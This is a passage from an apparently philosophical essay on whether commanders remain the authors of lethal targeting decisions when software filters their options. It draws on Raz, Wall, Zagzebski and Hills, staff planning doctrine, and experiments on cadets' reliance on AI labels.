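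Brixel (2023), in *Freedom, Desire, and Necessity*, doubts that Raz's condition works when applied to single activities. People have no acceptable alternative to eating, yet they don't normally eat unfreely, because they may truly want to eat. Similarly, if a missile is heading for a hospital and an officer has one interceptor, she has only one acceptable choice. She makes it at once, but the decision is still hers because she sees the reason for it. Frankfurt's example of Jones, who could not have done otherwise, supports the same conclusion.

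In a contrary example from Wall, someone weighs several options and picks the best, then learns that it was the only one available. She would have made the same choice anyway, but Wall thinks she would feel that her choice had lacked something.

A better argument for applying a version of the condition to targeting is that the options determine which reasons the commander can act on. Suppose an analyst tells her that a drone will be able to see inside the warehouse tomorrow. That is a strong reason to wait, but she can't act on it if her only options are to destroy the warehouse tonight or remove it from the list for good. The officer with the interceptor doesn't have this problem, because she has no serious reason to choose an option she lacks.

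For lethal decisions, then, the condition could be that the options differ enough in kind for each serious reason to affect what happens. In most cases, waiting, observing further and not striking would all have to be real options. Wall is concerned with how options affect the chooser's well-being, but the commander's options mainly protect other people, so she can't excuse a narrow set by saying she is content with it.

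### Twelve strikes or three kinds of option

A commander who can approve or reject each of twelve nominations can choose among 4,096 combinations of strikes (2¹²). Another commander is deciding about one warehouse and has three options: strike tonight, watch for a day and strike only if the drone sees weapons, or leave it alone. The second commander has far fewer options, but she can act on a reason to wait.

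To see what the missing option is worth, suppose that 100 warehouses look equally suspicious, but 70 hold weapons and 30 hold furniture. If the army watches for a day, the drone makes no mistakes, but the enemy has time to empty 20 of the 70 weapons warehouses.

| Policy | Weapons stores destroyed | Furniture warehouses destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Strike all tonight | 70 | 30 |
| Watch for a day, then strike where the drone sees weapons | 50 | 0 |
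| Leave all alone | 0 | 0 |

Many officers would choose to keep watching the buildings if they could. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", an officer who thinks 70 weapons stores are too dangerous to leave alone may reasonably approve the strike. Even though she judged the evidence well, she would destroy furniture warehouses that she would have spared if she could have waited.

The "reject" button at least gives her the option of not striking. But counting buttons isn't enough, because the quality of the options also matters, as Wall points out. "Reject" may not seem worth choosing if her superior punishes rejections, and a "keep watching" button is useless if no drone is free.

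Adding an option can also steer people. A "keep watching" button may tempt a tired officer because it postpones an unpleasant decision. Suppose approvals fall from 80 to 45 per cent when a designer adds it. Some of the drop may come from officers who had a reason to wait, and some from officers who were glad not to decide. The designer could distinguish the two by checking whether officers chose to keep watching mainly at sites where another day would reveal something.

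### Alternatives that vanish upstream

Eli Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that removing options is a different problem from biasing the choice among them. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command. In automation bias, he writes, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because she gives the software's recommendation too much weight. In what he calls the triage trap, the software shows her one "best" target, and all she can do is approve it or not. His argument can be set out in four steps:

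1. Teaching a commander to be sceptical of recommendations helps her to reweigh the options she can see.
2. She cannot reweigh an option that never reached her.
3. So this training does not bring back options that the software removed.
4. So armed forces also need rules about what the software must show her.

Talbert contrasts this with an older failure in Iraq in 2003, when crews of Patriot air defence missiles trusted automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Those crews had contrary evidence but gave it too little weight, whereas a commander who sees "weapons store" on her screen may have none if the aid discarded the alternative label "repair shop".

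Step 2 is more convincing for particular sites than for kinds of option. An experienced officer knows that armies can wait, whether or not her screen has a button for it, but she can't consider a bridge that nobody has told her about. Talbert himself writes that in the reported use of Lavender, alternatives may have failed to reach the reviewer or may have been present "only nominally". An officer who knows she could wait but never seriously considers it in her 20 seconds is in a similar position to the Patriot crews, so the distinction between his two failures is less sharp than he suggests.

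His example from a training exercise also shows that a hidden option can sometimes be recovered. Software watching a hotel's cameras missed a role-player who left by a side exit, head lowered and simply disguised, and it ranked that camera's feed below others. When another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not proof. The analyst succeeded because the software had kept the footage and a separate source gave a reason to look at it.

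### Everyone chooses from a filtered set

A critic could answer that no decision-maker sees every possibility, and that human staffs also discard most of them before a briefing. The philosopher David Enoch, writing about consent, observes that people usually choose "from a heavily restricted set of options". If filtering alone defeated authorship, people would not be the authors of most of their decisions.

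Some filters do much more damage than others, and the number of options removed is a poor guide to the damage. If the 388 sites the aid dropped were all bakeries and blocks of flats, the commander lost nothing she had reason to want. Losing the bridge matters because it was a safer way to achieve the same end. Losing the option to watch for a day could matter more than either, although it is only one option.

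Wall thinks we should aim for more than an adequate set of options, so the commander may have a complaint about the bridge even if "strike", "watch" and "leave alone" are adequate. If we care about a person's autonomy and could give her a further option that would engage her, we have a reason to do so, although the burden of providing it may outweigh that reason. He describes the optimal set as the best one for her that is consistent with the fair claims of others.

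In targeting, those claims favor both a wider range of options and a faster decision. The people at the market need the commander to know about the bridge, while troops under rocket fire need her to decide soon. Each added option also takes some of her attention. In 90 seconds she could give three options 30 seconds each, but ten options only nine seconds each. So the best set for her is probably short and varied.

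The bridge might be missing from the commander's options because no satellite passed over it, or because her superior removed it to make sure she would bomb the weapons store. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that Raz's account is deeply relational, meaning that a person's autonomy depends partly on how others treat her. On that reading, the superior violates the commander's independence as well as narrowing her options. Wall agrees that unjustified interference leaves a person with a worse set of options than the same loss from natural causes would. He thinks the difference is usually small, but larger when the interference comes from someone as close to her life as an employer. The commander could rightly resent the removal, but, as with the decoys, her superior's intention does not change which options she can consider.

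### Withholding unlawful targets

A targeting aid that never nominates a hospital full of patients as a target removes an option. Raz would see no loss, because he holds that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good and requires only morally acceptable options. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that these claims are too strong. Wall explains that a bad option might matter because deliberately rejecting it can make a person's choice of something better more her own.

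Wall also discusses Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks Gauguin has an interest in being able to leave, since his life's work depends on it, but no claim to that option, because taking it wrongs his family. Similarly, a commander might gain something from refusing to bomb the hospital herself, but she has no claim to keep its patients at risk so that she can refuse. Withholding plainly unlawful targets from her may slightly reduce her autonomy, but not in a sense that should trouble anyone, and she is still free to judge the remaining strikes.

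Other cases are less clear because whether a strike is lawful can depend on whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the aid removes sites for failing that test, it has decided something the commander was supposed to decide. She may also assume that every site left on the list has passed a legal check. Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in operations centres.

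According to Holtzapffel, Raz argued that a good option still leaves plenty of room to act badly. He was answering critics who feared that people could not develop moral virtue if the state removed their bad options. Similarly, a commander who chooses a lawful target, such as a weapons store, can still act badly by hitting it at noon, when the market across the road is full.

### The power to ask for more

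Adding a "more options" button would not widen a narrow set if the button only brought up the next twelve sites by score. The commander would have twice as many nominations, but all of them would still be strikes. The analyst in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example asked for new strike options and got another strike. To learn about alternatives to striking, she would have to ask a broader question, such as how else the army could stop the rockets by Friday.

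She also needs a reason to ask. Suppose that 20 of every 100 lists leave out an important alternative, and she can't tell which from the screen. If she questions ten lists at random, she can expect to find two of the 20. With a note such as "three ways to cut this supply route, one shown", she would know which lists to question.

Talbert wants doctrine to specify when an aid must present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. This requirement would help the commander who doesn't suspect that anything is missing. But an aid that has to show three options could meet it with one serious strike and two absurd alternatives, which might make the strike look better than it is. The commander would then also need the power to demand a serious alternative. If the answer takes ten minutes, she must also be able to stop the 90-second clock.

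## The precedent of options prepared by a staff

A commander who wants an alternative to bombing a warehouse has traditionally asked her staff for one. Staff officers decided what to put before their superiors long before software did, and few people think this made the decisions any less the commander's. Defenders of targeting aids can turn that history into an argument:

1. Commanders have long chosen among options that their staffs selected and prepared.
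2. Those commanders were the authors of their choices.
3. An aid that selects and prepares options does the same kind of thing as a staff.
4. So a commander who chooses among an aid's options is the author of her choice.

Premise 3 has to mean that the two are alike in whatever matters for authorship, since they differ in other ways. Premise 2 is also weaker than it looks. Armies and historians would treat a plan as the commander's even if she had signed it unread, because she is accountable for it either way.

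### From guidance to decision

US Army staffs plan with a seven-step procedure called the military decision-making process. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) lists the steps as receipt of mission, mission analysis, four steps for courses of action (development, analysis, comparison and approval), and orders production. A course of action is one possible plan for carrying out the mission.

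Suppose the mission is to stop rockets from hitting a town by Friday. The commander gives her staff guidance about what she wants to achieve and what she wants to avoid. The staff works out what stands in the way and then develops several plans, such as bombing the weapons stores, destroying the bridge that supplies them, or landing troops where the enemy launches the rockets. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, names the five criteria that a plan must meet to survive screening:

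- Suitability: it would accomplish the mission.
- Feasibility: the force has the resources for it or can get them.
- Acceptability: the likely gain justifies the cost and risk.
- Distinguishability: it differs in substance from the other plans.
- Completeness: it covers the whole operation.

A helicopter landing is not feasible if no helicopters are free. Two bombing plans that differ only in the type of aircraft are not distinguishable, so the procedure already requires some of the variety that an adequate set of options needs.

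The staff then wargames each surviving plan, playing it out against the enemy's likely responses, compares the results and recommends one. The commander can accept the recommendation, alter it, pick another plan or send the staff back to start again. She can also step in earlier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Design and Planning* describes "touch points", short meetings and decision boards where planners get her direction. Stepping in early helps more because, according to the U.S. Army's *Planning*, gaps in a plan get progressively harder to repair after the first briefing on courses of action.

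Staffs don't always follow the procedure. Harrell (2026) reports in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* that divisions in large exercises typically go from developing a plan to choosing targets without wargaming the plan. The commander then approves a plan that nobody has tested against an enemy who reacts.

### From nomination to target list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a different process for individual targets. Analysts open an electronic folder on a proposed site, and the site joins a list of candidates once the folder meets a set standard. The commander can ask intelligence agencies to vet candidates that she thinks analysts may have mischaracterised or that civilians may also use. A validation board or similar body then checks that each target serves her objectives and that striking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.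 The air, land and other components of the force nominate validated targets for a fixed period, and staff officers merge these nominations into a ranked draft list for her approval.

The commander shapes this list at the start, by setting priorities and criteria, and at the end, by approving or changing it. She may delegate approval, and then a subordinate may be the author of the particular choices. Vetting leaves her authority intact. Its purpose is to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

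The draft can contain more targets than the force can hit, so the staff draws a "cut line" to show how far down the list its resources will probably reach. If there are 40 targets and enough aircraft for 25, the other 15 stay on the list, and the commander can ask why the 26th target wasn't ranked fifth. The aid that dropped 388 sites didn't show them to her, although a designer could easily display the ones just below the cut-off.

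This route belongs to deliberate targeting, which handles targets that planners know about in advance. Targets that turn up during operations go through a quicker process called dynamic targeting. Judging a warehouse in 90 seconds after software flagged it at 05:40 is closer to dynamic targeting. The boards are therefore a poor precedent for that decision, even though they look like the most careful part of human practice.

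### Throwaway plans and chosen weights

Brender, a retired US Army major who has taught the planning process, writes that staffs have become used to producing "a directed COA (with two throwaways)", where COA means course of action. The directed plan is the one the commander already wanted, and the throwaways bring the total to the expected three. They hide the fact that no real comparison was made, but the staff isn't steering the commander towards a plan of its own. She may be the author of the directed plan if she thought it through before asking for it. But a staff with a favourite plan could use throwaways in the same way on a commander who had not made up her mind, and the briefing would look the same.

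Brender wants three plans that could each succeed, partly because the two she rejects can serve as fallbacks or as the basis for deceiving the enemy. Even then the staff can influence the result through the comparison. In his method, planners score plans by how well they reduce the main risks. They must weight risks to the mission above risks to the force, but whether to count them double or triple is up to them. Suppose the two remaining plans get these scores out of 10:

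| Plan | Stops the rockets | Protects aircrews | Total if the mission counts double | Total if it counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the stores | 8 | 4 | 20 | 28 |
| Destroy the bridge | 6 | 9 | 21 | 27 |

The staff recommends the bridge with one weighting and the stores with the other, though the facts are the same. The people at the market across the road from the stores affect neither total unless somebody adds a criterion for them.

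Some military writers worry about staff influence. An article from NDU Press (2018) complains that the commander's role in decision-making has been "greatly reduced" and that the staff prepares a briefing for almost every step. It argues that she would not need the briefings if she were fully involved. The Strategic Studies Institute, an Army research body, notes that many officers can recall following the results of formal analysis when they knew they should have trusted their instincts.

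These points are a problem for premise 2. Suppose a staff offers an undecided commander one workable plan and two absurd ones, and she picks the workable one without asking questions. If we still call her the author, we are referring to her rank and her accountability for the decision. If we don't, authorship was already imperfect before anyone built a targeting aid, and an aid that matches such a staff will reproduce the defect. The precedent therefore supports only aids that resemble a staff working well, and that resemblance depends on several separate points.

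### Questions and objections

Commanders can question their staff. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, published a vignette in which an officer has 90 seconds to rule on a target that an ally's software generated with a confidence of 0.94. He can't fully audit the software, but he can ask his lawyer whose legal standard applies and put a question to the intelligence cell that spent sixteen hours studying the target. The article also proposes a short script of questions for the lawyer to ask the commander, ending with what the commander would ask if he had ten more seconds.

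Software can answer questions too. Noll and McConnell describe students at the US Army's staff college who had no intelligence officer in their group and used Claude, a language model, to judge which of five plans a simulated enemy was following. They instructed it to stop and ask when information was missing, and to recommend any better method. After 40 reports it gave one plan a probability of 60 to 65 per cent and another 30 to 35 per cent. The students thought it had given too little weight to the enemy's bridging equipment. When they disagreed with it, they made it justify its assertions, and they maintained its assessment as a standing contrary view.

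Designers can therefore build in much of the questioning and some of the dissent. A commander cannot question a bare risk score, but that limit does not apply to every kind of aid. The personal risk of objecting is harder to copy. An officer who tells an impatient general that a strike is wrong may damage his career, so his willingness to speak is evidence of how sure he is. Software has no career to risk, so its objections do not provide that evidence, but it also has no career reason to keep quiet, which could make it a more candid adviser if its makers want one.

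Decision aids also reduce the number of people who might object. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that Maven let units match the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq war with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. Suppose each soldier independently had a one in a thousand chance of spotting and reporting a particular error. The chance that somebody would report it is about 86 per cent with 2,000 soldiers and about 2 per cent with 20. Few of the 2,000 would have seen any given file, and the software may catch errors they missed, but an army that wants dissent would have to restore some of those positions.

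### Who answers for the advice

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that good staff officers "own" a problem, treating it as if the outcome will affect them personally. A planner who briefs a bad plan may lose his reputation or his post. Nobody can discipline a targeting aid this way, and redesigning the screen will not change that. In this respect the aid differs from a staff in principle, at least with present software.

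Whether the source of a recommendation will suffer for being wrong bears only indirectly on authorship. The commander can weigh the recommendation either way, much as she can weigh a thermometer reading. But if the source faces no consequences, she loses a reason to think that somebody checked it. An army can partly restore that reason by requiring a named officer to present each nomination and answer for it, as Wilcox and Metcalf expect a person to brief the plan and take responsibility for the consequences.

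An officer's name on a plan is not enough if the officer has only passed along a machine's work. In a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025, a team asked an AI system called Donovan for a plan and built on its answer, which ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw about half an hour into the game, yet one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and one team's experience can't establish how common this is, but it shows how a commander could receive a plan from a human staff, in the traditional way, without any officer having judged it. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to stop using the software if it starts to weaken their understanding of the plan.

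### The commander's intent

A staff plans from the commander's guidance and can ask her about anything it doesn't cover. An aid whose criteria an engineer fixed a year ago works without that guidance, but designers can close much of this gap. For example, COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army's research laboratory, takes the commander's description of the mission in text and images, proposes plans, and revises them after feedback.

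The problem arises when COA-GPT evaluates its plans, because its main score can leave out something the commander asked for. Gallitelli explains that this score adds 10 points for eliminating an enemy unit or seizing key terrain and subtracts 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. A plan that eliminates four enemy units and loses one friendly unit scores 30, while a plan that eliminates two and loses none scores 20. If the first plan also destroys the market, it still scores 30, even if the commander wrote "spare the market" in her guidance.

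A designer could subtract a point for each expected civilian death. The first plan would then stay ahead until it was expected to kill ten civilians, and somebody would have had to decide that ten was the right number. Staff officers also make such trade-offs, usually without writing down a number, but the commander can ask them how they made them. She could also ask to see the penalty and change it.

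Wilcox and Metcalf think a deeper difference remains. War keeps producing situations without precedent, and they argue that generative AI, which learns from past patterns, cannot reason through them as an experienced officer can. If they are right, an aid could not apply the commander's intent to a case she had not foreseen. They base this partly on exercises with a system built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but those exercises are weak evidence that all generative AI has this limit.

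### Three plans or forty

Harrell estimates that a division's planning cell, which has nine authorised posts, needs about two days to take an operation through every step of planning. Gallitelli says that a commander and staff can usually evaluate two or three courses of action, while the planning aid COA-GPT can generate dozens in seconds. A commander with an hour to review 40 plans would have 90 seconds for each. If the aid showed her only the three it scored highest, it would have discarded the other 37 using a score that may not account for civilians.

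Target lists complicate the contrast, because commanders approved many targets at once before decision aids existed. A general who approves 25 targets in one meeting may be the author of the priorities behind the list without having judged every strike on it. The reported rise in Gaza from 50 targets a year to 100 a day extends that practice much further, but the difference is still one of degree. An army could limit nominations to the number its commanders have time to examine. This safeguard is simple to design, but it is hard to keep in wartime because the army gives up some of the speed for which it bought the aid.

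### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose ten headquarters each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a certain kind of bakery for a fuel depot, so that on average one of them gets it wrong. If their staffs judge independently, the chance that all ten make the mistake is one in ten billion, and those that get it right can warn the others. If all ten use the same aid and it gives them all the same answer, there is a 10 per cent chance that they are all wrong and none can correct the others.

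Human errors can be correlated too. Gallitelli recounts that American units in Vietnam inflated their counts of enemy dead to please their superiors, and the same incentive distorted reports from many units at once. Only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success, according to a later study by General Douglas Kinnard. Shared training can also lead planners to make the same mistakes. Gallitelli sees an advantage in building doctrine into COA-GPT's prompts because it makes plans depend less on individual planners' experience, but planners with different experience are more likely to catch one another's mistakes.

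Adding more software does not necessarily add independent opinions. In a prototype that Noll and McConnell describe, one copy of Claude acts as chief of staff and assigns work to eight others, which play sections such as intelligence, logistics and protection. Different instructions may make them disagree usefully, but all nine could miss the same thing. People and software can also miss the same thing. In another 2025 exercise that Wilcox and Metcalf report, student strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack without mentioning Taiwan. The AI did not raise it either, since neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it, but the human facilitator noticed the omission.

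An army can reduce this correlation by using models from different developers, or by having a second team start from the raw evidence. Harrell recommends something similar for human staffs, because officers who receive a plan from another cell ask questions that its planners have stopped asking. Models that learned from much of the same material may still make the same mistakes, so the gap between them and a human staff would narrow but not disappear. If the intelligence and protection copies of one model both endorse a strike on Mill Road, the commander has learned less than she would if two officers had read the file separately and agreed.

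## When deferring to a reliable aid becomes abdication

A commander defers to her intelligence officer when she takes his word that a building is a barracks because she thinks his judgment is more reliable than her own. Few people would say that she has failed in her duty. If she also lets him decide whether the strike would justify the deaths of the family next door, many people would call that abdication, meaning deference on a matter she was bound to judge for herself. A good targeting aid makes it harder to tell acceptable deference from abdication, because the aid may be right more often than she is.

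### Raz on following an authority

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought any obedience to authority was a form of abdication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), he held that a rational person has an inviolable duty to act on her own assessment of right and wrong each time she acts, and that she breaches it whenever she obeys a command for reasons unrelated to the merits of the act commanded.

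In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that someone normally has authority over a commander if she would probably do better at following the reasons that already apply to her by treating that person's directives as binding than by working from those reasons herself. A bomb-disposal officer who orders her behind a wall meets this test, because she already has reason to stay alive and he knows more about explosions.

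Raz adds the pre-emption thesis, which holds that the directive replaces her own assessment instead of being weighed alongside it. If she thinks a ditch looks safer than the wall, she sets that opinion aside. Otherwise she would overrule the expert whenever she felt strongly enough, and lose much of the benefit of having him there. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, groups Raz with thinkers who recommend an imperfect procedure because it works best in the long run.

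Pre-emption can be limited in scope. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction replaces an employee's view of what is efficient but may not replace her view that the task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, the label "barracks" could replace the commander's guess about a building without replacing what she knows about the clinic across the road.

Raz thinks that deference of this kind is compatible with autonomy. In a passage quoted in Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017), he writes that someone who follows an authority, takes advice or uses a technical device keeps her "ultimate self-reliance", because she uses her own judgment to decide whose lead to follow. Kirby replies that this is true only if she reliably believes that the authority is legitimate, and he finds Raz inconsistent about whether this belief is required. An officer who follows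 an aid only because her superior punishes officers who reject its recommendations might conform to her reasons very well, but she has made no judgment about the aid.

A reliable belief requires evidence, and Raz thinks the inquiry behind it should suit the importance of the matter. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises his theory for requiring that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. The requirement seems right for a targeting aid, though it is demanding. Suppose the commander identifies 80 per cent of buildings correctly, and an aid gets 18 out of 20 test cases right. An aid only as accurate as she is would get at least 18 right about one time in five, so 20 cases are too few to justify deferring to it.

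Raz also sets an independence condition, which matters more for abdication. Authority is legitimate only where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. The condition mainly protects a person's control over her own life, such as her choice of career. A commander deciding about other people's lives can't claim that protection. But if the people at risk are owed a human's judgment on some question, deferring to the aid on that question fails the condition, however accurate the aid is.

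Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for giving him authority. A good accountant could improve most people's finances but has no right to order them to save. The objection counts against treating the word "strike" on a screen as an order, but not against treating a targeting aid's label as a reason to believe something, as one would a doctor's diagnosis.

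### Zagzebski on belief

Linda Zagzebski adapted Raz's model to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, reads the book's central idea as a parallel between authority over belief and authority over action. As Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, Zagzebski holds that a person should let an authority's belief stand in for her own if she conscientiously judges that the resulting belief is more likely to survive her later reflection than one she forms herself. The authority's belief then replaces her other reasons, and she would have had equal reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS devices as authorities, so a targeting aid could be one too.

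One of her arguments is that people who trust their own faculties must, to be consistent, give some trust to other people, whose faculties are similar. This argument doesn't extend to software, because a targeting aid doesn't form beliefs as the commander does. The commander therefore owes it no initial trust of this kind and has to rely on its record.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that replacing all of one's earlier reasons causes problems. Suppose the commander has watched soldiers drilling in a yard, and the aid then labels the building a barracks. On Zagzebski's view, the commander should now believe the building is a barracks because of the label and stop relying on what she saw. That seems wasteful, since the soldiers are still good evidence. A defender of Zagzebski's view could answer that the commander may return to her own evidence if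 the label turns out to come from a software fault.

Labels that look absurd are a harder case. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends the view that laypeople should not use their own reasons about a subject once an expert has spoken, but he also examines expert verdicts that strike them as outrageous. If the aid labels a building with a red cross on its roof "barracks", it has either detected something the commander can't see or made a mistake. How often she should trust her own reaction over the label depends partly on how well she can tell which has happened.

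### Overruling an aid that is usually right

Suppose an aid and a commander each judge whether 100 buildings are barracks. The aid is right about 90, and she would be right about 80 on her own. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree about 26 buildings, and the aid is right about 18 of those. Her results depend on how she handles the disagreements:

| What she does | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
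| Overrules the aid at every disagreement | 80 |
| Always defers | 90 |
| Corrects 5 of the aid's errors and wrongly reverses 3 correct labels | 92 |
| Corrects 5 errors and wrongly reverses 5 correct labels | 90 |

The last three rows follow from one sum:

correct verdicts = 90 + errors corrected − correct labels reversed

She can therefore beat the aid despite being the worse judge, but only if she is selective about overruling it. To reach 92, she overrules it in 8 of the 26 disagreements and defers in the other 18. If she catches half of its ten errors, she breaks even at five wrong reversals, or one for every 18 labels it got right. With an aid that is right 98 times in 100, half the errors is just one, and a single wrong reversal cancels the gain from catching it.

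If she cannot tell when to trust her own judgment over the aid's, Raz's advice to defer every time is sound. But she may know, for example, that most of the aid's errors come from database entries more than five years old. She could then treat it as an authority on buildings with recent evidence and examine the others herself. This limits the scope of pre-emption, and it works as long as she keeps the skill to find the errors.

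Always deferring about barracks need not cost her authorship of the strike. She still has to decide whether to destroy the building.

The sum also weights all mistakes equally. Suppose the five errors she corrects are homes that the aid labeled as barracks, while each wrong reversal leaves a real barracks standing. If destroying a home is three times as bad as missing a barracks, she breaks even at 15 wrong reversals instead of five, although she would then be right about only 80 buildings. She could not determine whether three is the correct weight from any record of how often the aid was right about barracks.

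### Cadets who ignored the labels

In the Australian experiments mentioned earlier, AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe testing 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each cadet played a gunner with a remote weapon, covering a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

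Each cadet watched 12 of 24 short clips in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and clicked a mouse to fire. A third of the 24 clips had correct labels like those object-recognition software produces, a third had incorrect labels, and the rest had none. The team counted a decision as correct if the cadet shot someone with a weapon or spared someone without one.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, give a fuller account. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the labels had no effect, the team wondered whether the clips were too easy, so it darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets. The percentages of correct decisions were:

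| Labels | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6 | 69.4 |
| None | 78.2 | 66.7 |
| Incorrect | 75.9 | 72.2 |

The paper attributes these figures to one of its two sets of clips, but they match the averages across both sets. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round, and the cadets remained confident even when they were wrong.

The cadets were wrong fairly often. When a clear but incorrectly labelled clip showed a person in military clothing, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues modelled the chance of a correct decision as 94 per cent if he held a rifle and 32 per cent if he held an unusually shaped camera. They suggest that the cadets hesitated to pull the trigger, but that is hard to reconcile with an estimate that the cadets would shoot about two in three people holding the camera.

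Ignoring the labels was also reasonable, because half of them were wrong. An aid with that record fails Raz's test. The team had warned the cadets that labels could be mistaken, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first error. The team suggests that future experiments use an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, which would be a much better test of whether people defer when they should.

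The labels may have affected decisions even though the effect was not statistically significant. For blurred clips of a person in military clothing with a rifle, the estimated rate of correct decisions was 87 per cent with incorrect labels and 70 per cent with no labels. With only 27 cadets in the round, even that gap was not significant. The cadets also reported that labels influenced them more when they couldn't see well. In blurred footage, they said an incorrect label had made their decision worse in 45.2 per cent of cases.

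By contrast, participants in the robot experiment described earlier followed unreliable advice and did worse, but *Black Box Warfare* found that Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human analysts. None of these studies alone is a sound basis for predicting how far officers will defer in a war.

The labels in both Australian studies identified objects but gave no ethical advice, despite the word "ethical" in the papers' titles. The cadets decided whether to shoot. To test whether people adopt a machine's moral verdict, researchers would have to show them one, such as "firing here would be wrong", while keeping the facts on the screen the same.

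### Whether civilian harm is excessive

Troops who capture a building can find out whether it was a barracks, but they can't check in the same way whether six civilian deaths were too many. The legal test, proportionality, is whether the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers judge a commander's decision by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes this standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information available at the time.

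Dorsey argues that software encourages officers to treat this judgment as a calculation. One part of it, estimating how many people a strike will probably kill, is a calculation. If an aid predicts 200 civilian deaths across 100 strikes and investigators count 350, it has been underestimating the harm. A commander could be justified in deferring to an aid with a good record on these estimates, provided the commander knows which deaths it counts. A forecast of deaths from the blast would leave out patients who die later because the strike closed their clinic.

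The forecast can still anchor the judgment that follows it, as Dorsey warns. If the aid predicts four deaths and a later drone pass shows a school bus arriving, an officer might raise her estimate to eight when 30 would be more realistic.

Armed forces have also put numbers on the acceptable level of harm. Under a casualty cut-off value, an officer may authorize a strike without asking a superior if projected civilian deaths fall below a set figure. Dorsey quotes a source on Lavender who said Israeli forces could bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, and kill 20 civilians as collateral damage, without special permission.

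A cut-off of ten expected civilian deaths would let an officer approve a strike expected to kill nine civilians to destroy one parked lorry, even though that would very probably be excessive. She would need a superior's approval for a strike expected to kill 11 to stop a rocket aimed at a full hospital, even though that might not be excessive. The cut-off has some use as a rule about who must approve a strike. But an officer who uses it to decide the legal question of whether the expected civilian harm is excessive has let whoever chose the figure make that judgment for her.

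Someone could object that the reasonable commander standard does supply an answer to check an aid against. Suppose a panel of 100 experienced commanders reviews past strikes. An aid predicts the majority's verdict 90 per cent of the time, while the officer using it agrees with the majority 80 per cent of the time. The normal justification thesis then seems to imply that she should defer to the aid about proportionality as well.

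The objection has some force, because agreement among well-informed judges is evidence that they are right. But members of a panel drawn from an army that has grown used to heavy civilian losses might all make the same mistake, and an aid trained on their verdicts would repeat it while scoring very well against those verdicts. Investigators can settle whether a building is a barracks by looking inside, but to check a judgment about proportionality they can only ask more people or examine the arguments.

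Dorsey also argues that algorithmic systems cannot handle ambiguity or moral deliberation. This is a weaker reason for keeping the judgment with the commander, because it loses force as machines get better at judging. In the staff-college exercise described earlier, a language model gave probabilities for competing enemy plans, and such models can also set out moral considerations on both sides of a question.

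### Accepting a moral verdict without its grounds

Suppose an aid advises on proportionality itself, has a good record with the panel, and marks a strike "not excessive". A commander who simply accepts this is practising what philosophers call pure moral deference. She relies on the aid for the moral answer, not only for the facts behind it.

In a 2009 paper, Sarah McGrath asked why pure moral deference seems so odd. If there are moral facts, some people may know them better than others, and relying on those people should be as ordinary as relying on a doctor. In later work she pointed to the difficulty of checking a moral adviser's reliability. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but to check a moral adviser we have to use moral judgment, which is what we were unsure of.

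Alison Hills gave a different explanation, also in 2009. In her example, Eleanor realises that eating meat raises moral questions but doesn't think them through. She asks a reliable friend, who says that it is wrong, and she believes him. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why it is wrong that would let her explain the answer and work out new cases. Hills thinks that people need this understanding to act well for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. Hills does not object to moral advice, where a person listens to somebody's reasons and then makes up her own mind.

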